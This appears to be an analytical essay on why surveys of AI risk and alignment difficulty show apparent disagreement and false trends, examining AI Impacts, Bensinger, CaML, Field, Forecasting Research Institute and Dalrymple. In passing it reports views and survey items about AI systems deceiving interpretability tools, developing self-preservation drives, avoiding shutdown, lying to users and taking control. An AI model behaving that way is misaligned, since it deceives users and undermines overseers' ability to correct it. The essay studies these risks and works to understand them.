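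They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell asks governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. A regulator could set a total for the whole industry and divide it among systems. If the limit were a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe over ten years, and 20 independent systems had equal shares, each could have a risk of about 0.005 per cent a year. A company could not then use the expectation that a competitor would exceed its share as a reason to raise its own.

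## How unstated choices create apparent disagreement

Suppose Clara, David and Elena each estimate the chance that misalignment causes a particular disaster within ten years, assuming developers do as much safety work as they do now. Clara and David give the same figure, and Elena gives a different one.

| Case | Clara and David | Elena |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI in a monitored laboratory | 1% | 4% |
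| The same AI in wide use | 8% | 10% |
| Superintelligence in wide use | 40% | 15% |

An interviewer asks Clara and David how hard alignment is. Clara is thinking of the laboratory case and says "easy". David is thinking of the superintelligence case and says "very hard". The interviewer records a sharp disagreement, although they agree on every number in the table. If a thousand people had the same estimates as Clara and David, and half of them thought of each case, a survey would show an evenly split field. Surveying more people would only measure the split more precisely.

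Elena really does disagree with Clara and David, but she isn't always the more pessimistic one. Her risk estimate for the laboratory system is four times theirs, perhaps because she thinks monitors miss a lot. Her estimate for superintelligence is less than half theirs, so she probably doesn't think a system is much more dangerous when it is smarter than its overseers. She might want to spend money on better monitoring, while Clara and David would rather stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

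Asking only about the laboratory, at a tolerance of 5 per cent, would reveal none of this. All three would say that the system is aligned enough, because 1 per cent and 4 per cent are both below the limit. All three would answer no in the other two cases at the same tolerance. To separate them with a yes-or-no question, the interviewer would have to pick a tolerance between their estimates, such as 3 per cent for the laboratory or 20 per cent for the superintelligence. Elena would be the only one to say no to the first question and the only one to say yes to the second.

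### What respondents say they assumed

Most surveys don't ask people what they had in mind when they answered, but some also collect comments. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) describes a survey of people working on long-term risks from AI. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, sent it to about 117 people there and at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 answered.

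He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because people hadn't done enough technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20 per cent and 30 per cent, but one person answered 2 per cent to the second question and another answered 96 per cent.

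Neither question names a system, a setting or a period. Several respondents noticed that the second question could mean different things, and three said how they would have answered under another reading.

| Answer given | Answer on the other reading | What the other reading changes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 15% | Leaves out futures that disappoint only because AI never became capable enough |
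| 56% | 38% | Takes "what the people deploying them wanted" literally, even if they wanted something bad |
| 96% | 85% | Doesn't count a disaster as unintended if the people deploying the AI didn't care what it did |

The first respondent would move from well above the median to half of it. The third would remain one of the most pessimistic people in the survey, although her estimated chance of avoiding the loss would rise from 4 to 15 per cent. A clearer question would have changed both answers, but the two would still have disagreed.

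Other respondents were unsure what they were comparing. One asked whether the second question compared a future in which AI systems somehow do what people want with the future we can expect, or with a serious effort to solve alignment. Another pointed out that "drastically less than it could have been" describes both the destruction of the world and a wonderful future that might have been better still. That respondent compromised between the two readings and answered 20 per cent to both questions.

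For the first question, Bensinger asked people to imagine ten thousand top researchers doing the equivalent of 200 years of safety work before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI). One respondent still saw two ways to read this. The respondent thought the effort would do a lot of good if those researchers built the system themselves, but if they handed a blueprint to somebody else, that person might ignore it. The respondent assumed the blueprint and answered 15 per cent, but would have answered about 30 per cent if the researchers were building the system.

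We can't tell from these comments how common the problem is. People chose whether to write them, and those who gave high probabilities tended to write more. Someone who read the question in an unusual way without noticing would not have reported it.

A person can also give very different answers to two similar questions and be right both times. One respondent answered 20 per cent to Bensinger's first question and 90 per cent to his second, because she thought safety research was necessary but far from sufficient. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and, as far as you know, might have one on three others. One in six is a reasonable answer if somebody asks how confident you are that a star will come up, and four in six is reasonable if they ask whether a star could come up. CSET argues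 that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance of this kind, so a single probability may not be the best way to express it. Two researchers who know equally little could appear to disagree widely because one gives the low figure and the other the high one.

The same problem came up in polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. In June 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked forum members to vote on disputed statements about alignment and to point out any that were ambiguous. The organisers belong to Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. For a second set of polls, CaML added footnotes that defined some terms and asked people to assume a period of about two years unless a statement said otherwise.

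One reader wrote that he would like to take part but didn't know how to answer, because his answers could range "from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on definitions". He could see AGI as something people had already achieved or would never achieve. He also asked whether the statement that benchmarks will become useless meant 90 per cent or 99.9 per cent of them, and how useless. He suggested making the questions precise enough to publish on Metaculus, though he accepted that fewer people would take part.

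An organiser agreed that there might be a trade-off between clarification and accessibility, and promised to think about how specific future questions should be. The concern is fair, since a five-minute poll can't have a page of definitions for each statement. But another participant had already changed an answer "quite a lot" after reading a comment and realising that the organisers hadn't meant what she thought.

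CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports 1,444 forum votes on 15 statements, and 14 researchers' private answers to most of them. Everyone used an 11-point scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). One statement was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from the tools researchers use to examine a model's internal workings. Eighty-four per cent of forum voters agreed, while the researchers averaged +0.4, close to neutral. One researcher thought the statement would be true only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave AIs a lot of influence over training. Another said the answer would "depend a lot on specifics".

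A vote near zero could therefore mean "it depends on the setting and the safety work" or that the person had no idea, and CaML acknowledges that it couldn't tell these apart. The difference between the two groups is also hard to interpret because the organisers clarified the statements after the researchers gave feedback, so the forum members voted on clearer versions. The researchers were an unusual sample too, since one reader counted about five of the 14 who seemed to work mainly on the welfare of animals or digital minds.

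Forum voters were most divided over the statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML suggests that people who agreed may have meant neglect relative to how much suffering is at stake, while people who disagreed may have been comparing AI safety researchers with the general public. Somebody could believe both. The organisers conclude that confusion over terms is adding to disagreement in the field. This is plausible, but it is their impression from the comments, and they didn't ask people to vote again with the terms defined.

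### Wordings assigned at random

Researchers can measure the effect of wording by randomly giving respondents different versions of a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that did this for AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers. In autumn 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues responded, about 15 per cent of those contacted.

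They asked 1,714 of these people when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Since an occupation seems to be made up of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. Yet the two dates are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

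This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, as Grace and colleagues point out. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have been thinking of physical work, or of employers replacing their staff, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. The researchers don't know which of these explains the gap.

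Another comparison in the same survey kept the definition of high-level machine intelligence the same but asked about it in two ways. For every milestone, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of reaching it to be 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half estimated the probability of reaching it within given numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they gave them equal weight. The date of 2047 depends partly on that decision.

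They also asked about extinction in several ways. Respondents to the question in the first row of this table divided 100 per cent among possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. The researchers randomly gave each person one of the other three questions.

| What respondents estimated | Number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
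| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The question about losing control is narrower than the one above it in the table, because every extinction caused by uncontrollable AI is also an extinction caused by AI. People should therefore give it the same probability or a lower one, but on average they gave it a higher one. If the two wordings drew the same average answer, a gap as large as the observed 3.2 points would appear in fewer than one survey in a hundred. The same thing happened in 2022 with smaller groups. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to believe in when they are told how it might happen.

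The mean of 9 per cent in the first row is also oddly low, because an extremely bad outcome seems at least as broad as extinction and respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Some people may have counted disempowerment as merely bad. Others may have given less to the worst outcome because they had to divide 100 per cent among several outcomes. Limiting the period to 100 years left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Either respondents thought that almost all the danger would come within a century, or many of them were already assuming a similar limit.

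Grace and colleagues cite a related experiment that found a much larger effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers are used to working with numbers, so the effect on them might be smaller. Some changes in wording make little difference. When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, respondents gave practically the same answers whether or not the definition included an extra example about bias in AI models.

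They report no such test for their question about how hard the alignment problem is. Even for extinction, a change in the average doesn't tell us how much of the disagreement among respondents comes from the wording. For that, we can split the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each wording + variance between the wordings' averages.

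Grace and colleagues assigned three extinction questions at random, and the standard deviations they report for the answers are between 22 and 26 points. The variance among answers to the same wording is therefore about 557. The variance between the three averages is about 3, so the choice of wording accounts for roughly 0.6 per cent of the total, and the rest is among people who read the same question.

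But people who read the same words can still think of different systems, because all three questions leave open how advanced the AI is and where it runs. Suppose that half the respondents in another survey share Clara's estimates and half share Elena's, and that half of each group imagines the laboratory while the other half imagines the superintelligence. The survey then collects equal numbers of four answers, 1 and 4 per cent for the laboratory and 40 and 15 per cent for the superintelligence. Their variance is 235.5. The averages for the two cases are 2.5 and 27.5 per cent, so the variance between the cases is 156.25. About two thirds of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the unstated case.

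With other estimates, the share could be close to zero or close to 100 per cent. Bensinger, CaML, and Grace and colleagues did not record which system each respondent had in mind, so we can't work out the share for alignment difficulty from their results. Researchers could measure it in an experiment.

### Disagreement that survives a shared definition

Unstated choices may not explain all the disagreement, because there is some evidence that it persists even when people agree on what they are talking about. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 per cent of those he emailed. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. He defined AGI for all of them as AI systems that are better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists.

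Field asked the experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their beliefs still fell into two clusters. People in one cluster tended to see AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, people could switch off any that misbehaved, and others overstated the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and they were more likely to be safety researchers.

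| Statement | Uses the defined term "AGI"? | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | Yes | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | Yes | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | No | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | No | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

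The first two rows are the better evidence of real disagreement because they are the statements the definition applies to. Safety researchers and academics differ by more than a point on both. However, there were only ten safety researchers, and these two statements are about when and how AGI might arrive, which doesn't settle how hard it would be to align.

The third row is closer to the subject but doesn't use the defined term. Someone thinking of a chatbot could say that people can always turn it off, while someone thinking of a superintelligence could deny it, and both could be right. The gap here is larger, at 1.6 points. But the gap is only about 0.4 on self-preservation, which Field's definition doesn't cover either, so vague terms don't always produce a large gap between the groups. Field thinks some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what AI is. One respondent told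 him that the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about today's language models.

Field's other explanation is that many experts don't know the arguments. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to think that others overstated the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Reading a short passage about AI risk hardly changed people's opinions. However, 24 of the 111 respondents dropped out before the last part of the survey.

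The Forecasting Research Institute went much further to get people to discuss the same thing. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing opinions work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, who had earlier put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The other 11 participants were worried about AI, and the researchers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent.

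All the participants forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse would count if, starting before 2100, the world's population stayed below one million, or its annual output below a trillion dollars, for at least a million years. For eight weeks in spring 2023, the participants read, argued on a forum and talked in pairs by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

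The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. By the end, the highest sceptic was at 2 per cent and the lowest worried participant at 2.4 per cent, so the groups didn't overlap. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so most of them weren't misunderstanding each other. They also didn't differ mainly about the near future. The best question they found that would be settled by 2030 was whether evaluators would discover that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

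The researchers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how far apart experts are in general. In the institute's earlier tournament, where participants weren't chosen for their disagreement, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. That gap was much smaller, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

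The gap in the collaboration also shrank a great deal when the researchers asked about other harms and a longer period.

| What participants forecast | Worried group | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

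The harms in the last row include extinction, misalignment halving the population, and people's average rating of their own lives falling below four out of ten. The two groups would nearly agree if asked whether AI will eventually do terrible damage, but would disagree widely if asked about extinction by 2100. We can't say how much of the change between these questions comes from the longer period, because the researchers also widened the range of harms. A sceptic might expect AI to cause a disaster in 2600, or expect it to make people miserable without killing them. The timing clearly matters, though. The worried group gave a median date of 2045 for when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, and the sceptics gave 2450.

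A shared definition can also leave out outcomes that some people worry about. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the project, one reader estimated that the project's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the existential risk he saw from AI. He thought it more likely that AIs would take control while the economy grew rapidly and some people remained alive. The institute replied that it had tried to include such outcomes but couldn't define them satisfactorily, and that its worried advisers had thought the narrower definition would cover enough. At least one participant lowered his forecast during the project because he had come to think a takeover more likely and an existential catastrophe, as defined, less likely. His forecast moved towards the sceptics', but he may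 have been just as worried as before.

The definition also specifies the harm and the deadline but not the system, so each forecast combines an opinion about which systems people will have built by 2100 with an opinion about how dangerous they will be. The groups partly agreed about which systems people will have built. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of intellectual work, and the median worried participant gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about when AI would go far beyond that.

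An example with invented numbers suggests how much differences in timing could explain. Suppose an existential catastrophe can happen only after AI has displaced humans. A worried participant thinks displacement by 2100 is 80 per cent likely, so her 20 per cent forecast of catastrophe implies a 25 per cent risk if displacement happens. A sceptic thinks displacement is 10 per cent likely, so his 0.12 per cent forecast implies a 1.2 per cent risk if it happens. The difference in timing accounts for a factor of eight. The remaining factor of about 21 is a disagreement about how the same kind of system would behave, or how well people would deal with it. This fits the reasons of the participants, who differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

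The two groups may have differed much less about how much risk to accept. One sceptic said he considered a 1 per cent risk high. Another thought policy should be the same whether AI had a 1 per cent or a 25 per cent chance of killing 60 per cent of humanity, because both were far too high. At a tolerance of 0.1 per cent by 2100, the median forecasts of both groups would have implied that AI would not be aligned enough, although one forecast was 167 times the other.

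## How unstated choices create false trends

AI Impacts asked AI researchers many of the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and readers compare the answers to see whether opinion has changed. The comparison only works if respondents understand the questions the same way each time. When a question doesn't name a system, people answer about whichever one they think of, and that may change as AI advances. The average answer can then shift even if nobody has changed their mind.

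Suppose every respondent rates the difficulty of aligning human-level AI at 4 on a scale from 1 to 10, and that of aligning superintelligence at 8. An interviewer asks them only how hard alignment is. In the first year, 70 per cent think of human-level AI and 30 per cent think of superintelligence, so the mean is

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2.

Over the next year, human-level AI starts to look like something companies will soon sell, and more people think about what might come after it. Only 40 per cent now think of human-level AI, and the mean is

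0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4.

A journalist could report that researchers think alignment has become harder, but each of them would still give the same two ratings.

Now suppose that alignment methods also improved during the year, so everyone lowered both ratings by one point. The mean is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.4, up from 5.2 in the first year, so alignment appears slightly harder even though every respondent thinks it has become easier.

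### Separating beliefs from the mix of targets

An interviewer who knows which system each respondent had in mind can split the change into two parts. For each target system,

belief part = average share × change in rating,

mix part = change in share × average rating.

The average share is halfway between the shares in the two years, and the average rating is halfway between the two ratings. The parts for all the targets add up to the change in the mean.

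| Target | Share | Rating | Belief part | Mix part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 70% → 40% | 4 → 3 | 0.55 × −1 = −0.55 | −0.3 × 3.5 = −1.05 |
| Superintelligence | 30% → 60% | 8 → 7 | 0.45 × −1 = −0.45 | 0.3 × 7.5 = 2.25 |
| Total | | | −1.0 | +1.2 |

The belief part lowers the mean by one point, because everyone lowered their ratings by that amount. The mix part raises it by 1.2, so the mean rises by 0.2. Demographers make a similar separation when they compare death rates, because a town with many old people has a higher death rate than a younger town even if people of every age are equally healthy in both.

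The averages matter when the ratings change by different amounts. Suppose the shares shift as before, but respondents lower only their rating for superintelligence, from 8 to 6. The mean is then 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2, the same as the year before. The belief part would be −0.6 using the first year's shares and −1.2 using the second year's. The average shares give −0.9, which cancels the mix part of +0.9. A flat line in a chart of survey results could therefore hide a large change of opinion about superintelligence, the system that worries people most.

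Without a record of which system each respondent had in mind, we can only estimate how much a change in the mix of systems might affect the mean rating. If superintelligence is rated 4 points higher than human-level AI, the mean would rise by half a point if one respondent in eight switched from rating human-level AI to rating superintelligence.

The mix of systems people have in mind could also shift the other way. Someone who had thought about alignment only for a hypothetical superintelligence might start using a chatbot every day and judge the difficulty of aligning that instead. The average reported difficulty would fall, which would look like progress.

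A phrase such as "today's AI" can create a false trend even if everyone interprets it the same way, because it refers to a more capable system every year. A respondent who expects risk to rise with capability would have to rate its risk higher each time, without having learned anything new. A change in risk tolerance can also create a false trend, because someone who becomes stricter about risk will say that alignment takes more work even if nothing else has changed.

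### The same researchers three years later

Asking the same people again is one way to check whether researchers have changed their minds. In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, as reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They received 84 replies and matched 49 of them to forecasts from 2016. These 49 people answered in the same format as before, with the same definition of high-level machine intelligence. The date by which their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of achieving it moved from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076 in the 2019 survey.

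The statistical evidence for the 14-year shift is weak. Among researchers who estimated probabilities for given numbers of years, a test of the change gave a p-value of 0.03, meaning a difference at least that large would appear about 3 per cent of the time if nothing had really changed. Among those who estimated years for given probabilities, the p-value was 0.86. Tests on the whole group found no significant change.

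Someone using only the probability estimates would report that researchers had become more cautious, while someone using only the year estimates would report no change. Even if nobody had changed their mind, two independent tests would have about a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.97²) of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower. The differing results also don't show that the two formats measure different things, because a test on a small group can miss a real change.

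The questions also introduce a small shift because they count years from the survey date. "Within 40 years" meant by 2056 in the 2016 survey and by 2059 in the 2019 survey. A researcher who answered "30 per cent within 40 years" both times had moved her forecast back by three years, perhaps without meaning to. If all 49 had repeated their answers, the combined date would have moved from 2062 to about 2065, which leaves about 11 of the 14 years to explain.

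Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 296 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2018, and found a 50 per cent date of 2060. They recalculated the 2016 date with their own method and got 2058. They interpret the similar dates as a sign that opinion was stable. But they had given the new respondents an easier milestone. Machines only had to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019, whereas the earlier milestone required machines to do every task better and more cheaply. Respondents who read the definition closely should have expected machines to reach the easier milestone sooner.

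There are two possible explanations for why they didn't. Researchers may have become more cautious between 2016 and 2019, with the easier definition hiding the change. That would fit the direction in which the 49 moved. Or they may have answered about a general idea of human-level AI and paid little attention to the definition. Nobody randomly assigned the two definitions within the same survey, so we can't tell which happened. The new definition did help later comparisons by fixing the human standard at 2019, since that standard would otherwise rise as workers got better tools.

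Even the method of averaging can reverse a small trend. Grace and colleagues combined the individual forecasts from the 2016 survey differently from Zhang and got 2061. Comparing their 2061 with Zhang's 2060 suggests that human-level AI had come slightly closer, but Zhang's own two dates suggest that it had moved slightly further away.

The same problem affects comparisons over a longer time. Zhang and colleagues count 19 surveys since 1972 and note that forecasts have become later since 2016, with most dates now between 2040 and 2070. The change coincided with a stricter definition. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace says that a date of 2057 seemed surprisingly late given recent progress in machine learning, but less so because her team had tightened the definition, partly out of concern that earlier respondents had imagined a relatively low level of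 performance. Forecasts may therefore have become later partly because respondents were answering a harder question.

A comparison can still be useful after a definition changes. The 2016 survey asked when particular tasks would be feasible for a well-resourced laboratory, while the 2019 survey asked when somebody would achieve them and make the result public. Nobody can achieve a task before it is feasible, so if opinions had stayed the same, the 2019 dates should have been the same or later. For 13 of 18 tasks they were earlier. Researchers' forecast for when AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. The change of wording can't have caused this, though some of the statistical tests didn't find a significant difference between the two groups of researchers. If the 2019 dates had been later, either the new wording or a change of opinion could have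 been the cause.

The more recent shift in forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, also seems to be real. In 2023, even respondents given the question format that produces later dates put a 50 per cent chance 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

### How hard is Russell's problem?

One question repeated in the AI Impacts surveys is about the difficulty of alignment itself. Respondents first read a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell. He says the concern with highly advanced AI is its ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". The system's goal may not match human values, which are hard to specify, and any sufficiently capable system will try to keep existing and acquire resources to succeed at its task.

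Russell adds that a system which controls many things but whose goal depends on only some of them will often push the rest to extremes. Suppose people tell an AI to run a factory as cheaply as possible and don't mention pollution. If filtering the waste costs money, the plan that best meets the AI's goal is to filter none of it. Russell compares this to King Midas, in whose story "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

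The survey then asks whether this is an important problem and how valuable it is to work on it today. It also asks, "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?", with the possible answers "much easier", "easier", "as hard as other problems", "harder" and "much harder". In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 36 per cent of respondents chose "harder" and 21 per cent chose "much harder".

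57 per cent thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI. We should be careful about comparing that share with the answers to the same item in 2016, because the question leaves out all three choices that determine how hard alignment is. "Highly advanced AI" could mean a good automated researcher or a superintelligence. The summary omits where the system runs, who could stop it, and how reliably it must do what people want before the problem counts as solved. One respondent might therefore be thinking of a method that usually works and another of a guarantee.

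The kind of system respondents had in mind had probably changed by 2023. Russell's argument describes a system that maximises an explicit mathematical goal, which is close to how the game-playing systems of 2016 worked. The 2023 respondents had just seen ChatGPT's first year. Many may have rated how hard it is to get a language model to follow instructions, while others rated the kind of system Russell described.

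The question also compares alignment with "other problems in AI", which change over time. In 2016 those problems included beating the best poker players and outperforming people on Atari games. Zhang and colleagues report that AI systems had done both by March 2020, although researchers in 2016 had put the chance of reaching the Atari milestone by late 2033 at only 50%. If researchers solve the easier problems first, the remaining ones are harder on average, so alignment's rating could fall from "harder" to "as hard as other problems" without any progress on alignment. The rating could also move towards "much harder" if a new method made most other problems easy but did nothing for alignment.

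Someone who doesn't think Russell's argument describes a real problem also has no obvious answer. She might choose "much easier" because she sees nothing to solve, or she might refuse to answer. If more people took the argument seriously, fewer might choose "much easier", and the problem would seem to have become harder.

The same surveys contain questions about catastrophe, which AI Impacts asked in both 2022 and 2023.

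| What respondents estimated | Mean in 2022 | Mean in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has an extremely bad long-run outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control AI causes the same | 20.5% | 19.4% |

Researchers' fear of catastrophe fell by about a third in a year according to the first row, but hardly changed according to the other two. The 2022 figures in those two rows come from only 149 and 162 people, so the margin of error on each change is about four points either way, and a modest fall is possible. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, but if the new respondents were just less worried, all three answers should have dropped. Perhaps some people interpreted the first question differently in 2023. Respondents expected high-level machine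 intelligence 13 years earlier than those surveyed the year before, and they may have imagined something more like the chatbots they already knew.

### What Dalrymple held fixed

One person's estimate can also change because they have a different system in mind. In January 2026, according to Transformer, David Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Dalrymple was then a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where his project aimed to get useful work out of AI systems without having to trust them. His change of mind is among the largest that anyone in the field has made publicly, but the two figures may rest on different assumptions.

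The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, so the fall doesn't depend on researchers finding something better in the next few years. Transformer doesn't say whether the old figure used the same assumption. If the old figure allowed for future progress, the like-for-like fall would be even larger.

The system did change. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue published the same month, Dalrymple (writing as "davidad") and Vals, a pseudonymous AI safety teacher, discuss how Dalrymple's opinions developed. Fourteen years earlier he wasn't worried about AI, because he expected advanced minds to be drawn towards good values. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and he realised that a system could become strategically dangerous without becoming wise. In the year before the dialogue he became more optimistic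 again, because language models learn from human writing before they start to pursue goals.

He thinks today's models are in the right "basin", meaning that if they kept improving themselves, they would more likely than not end up with good values. He doesn't claim that they are already flawless overseers. He also still thinks AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, shows how to build a cold and amoral optimiser. He thinks it would be almost impossibly hard to give a language model the right values if developers had to train it from a random start by trial and error alone.

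So he seems to be about as worried as before about systems that learn from scratch, but he no longer expects developers to build advanced AI that way. The decomposition shows how much this could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he used to think it equally likely that advanced AI would come from each method, with an 80 per cent chance of extinction if it learned from scratch and 10 per cent if it started from human text. His overall estimate would have been 45 per cent. Now suppose he gives learning from scratch only a 5 per cent chance and puts the risk from the other method at 3 per cent. The new estimate is

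0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 3% ≈ 7%.

About 33 of the 38 points of decline come from a change in which system he expects, and about 5 from a change in how dangerous he thinks a given system is. In a survey, a shift in which systems people are judging may only reflect what they happened to think of. Here it would reflect a change in the actual risk, because the chance of extinction depends on what companies build. But it wouldn't mean that anyone had learned how to align the systems that worried him in 2016.

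In *How hard a problem is alignment*, Dearnaley writes that his estimate of the difficulty has also fallen over the past half-decade, primarily because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. He doesn't say how much each contributed.

The part of Dalrymple's change that concerns alignment itself is his opinion of how language models respond to training. He says that models trained heavily on automatically checked answers, notably OpenAI's o3, ended up further from robust alignment than models trained more on feedback from AI systems, notably Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers could test this claim about alignment methods. His evidence comes largely from long conversations in which he looks for signs of wisdom. In a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he says this evidence is so empirical that he can't pass it on to others. Vals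 objects that many users report that Opus 4.5 regularly lies to them, and that there may be ways out of the basin that nobody has noticed.

The harm he is estimating also needs care. By July his figure was "less than five percent", and he divided the remaining risk into five dangers:

- He is wrong that AI systems are drawn towards wisdom.
- Solar farms compete with agriculture for land.
- Someone uses AI to cause a biological catastrophe.
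- A country launches a military first strike with an unproven weapon.
- Two strong and violent coalitions go to war.

Only the first is plainly a failure of alignment, and several of the others could happen even if every AI did what its users wanted. If the five were equally likely, failed alignment would account for about one percentage point. The figure is therefore an estimate of danger from AI in general, and a war scare could raise it or a treaty could lower it even if alignment stayed as hard as before.

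He also leaves out some outcomes that other people would call disasters. He told the interviewer that the gradual disempowerment of biological humans is inevitable and not necessarily bad. He had told Vals that he doesn't want recognisably human systems to keep control of the long-run future. If AI Impacts asked him about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", he might give a far higher figure than he gives for extinction.

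The starting point varies too. In The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to the interview, the AI model Fable 5 wrote that his estimate had fallen from between 70 and 80 per cent in 2022. Both starting figures could be right if he had already become less worried before 2026. But a chart that began in 2022 would make the fall look much larger than one that began at 40–50 per cent, and neither chart would show how much of the fall came from better alignment.

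### Two ratings from Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model, describing the company's tests and the risks it sees. The card for Claude Opus 5 rated alignment risk "very low" in July 2026, and the card for Claude Opus 5.5 rated it "low" in September. These ratings make it look as though alignment got slightly worse in two months.

Each rating names its system, unlike most survey questions, but the two ratings concern different systems. Risk might have risen because the new model is more inclined to misbehave, because it has the same inclinations but can do more damage, or because customers give it more access. In the notation of the first section, the capability c and the setting s may both have changed, so a higher p doesn't show that alignment methods have become less effective. Anthropic's staff may also have found weaknesses in their own tests over the summer.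 If so, Opus 5 was riskier than they thought when they rated it in July.

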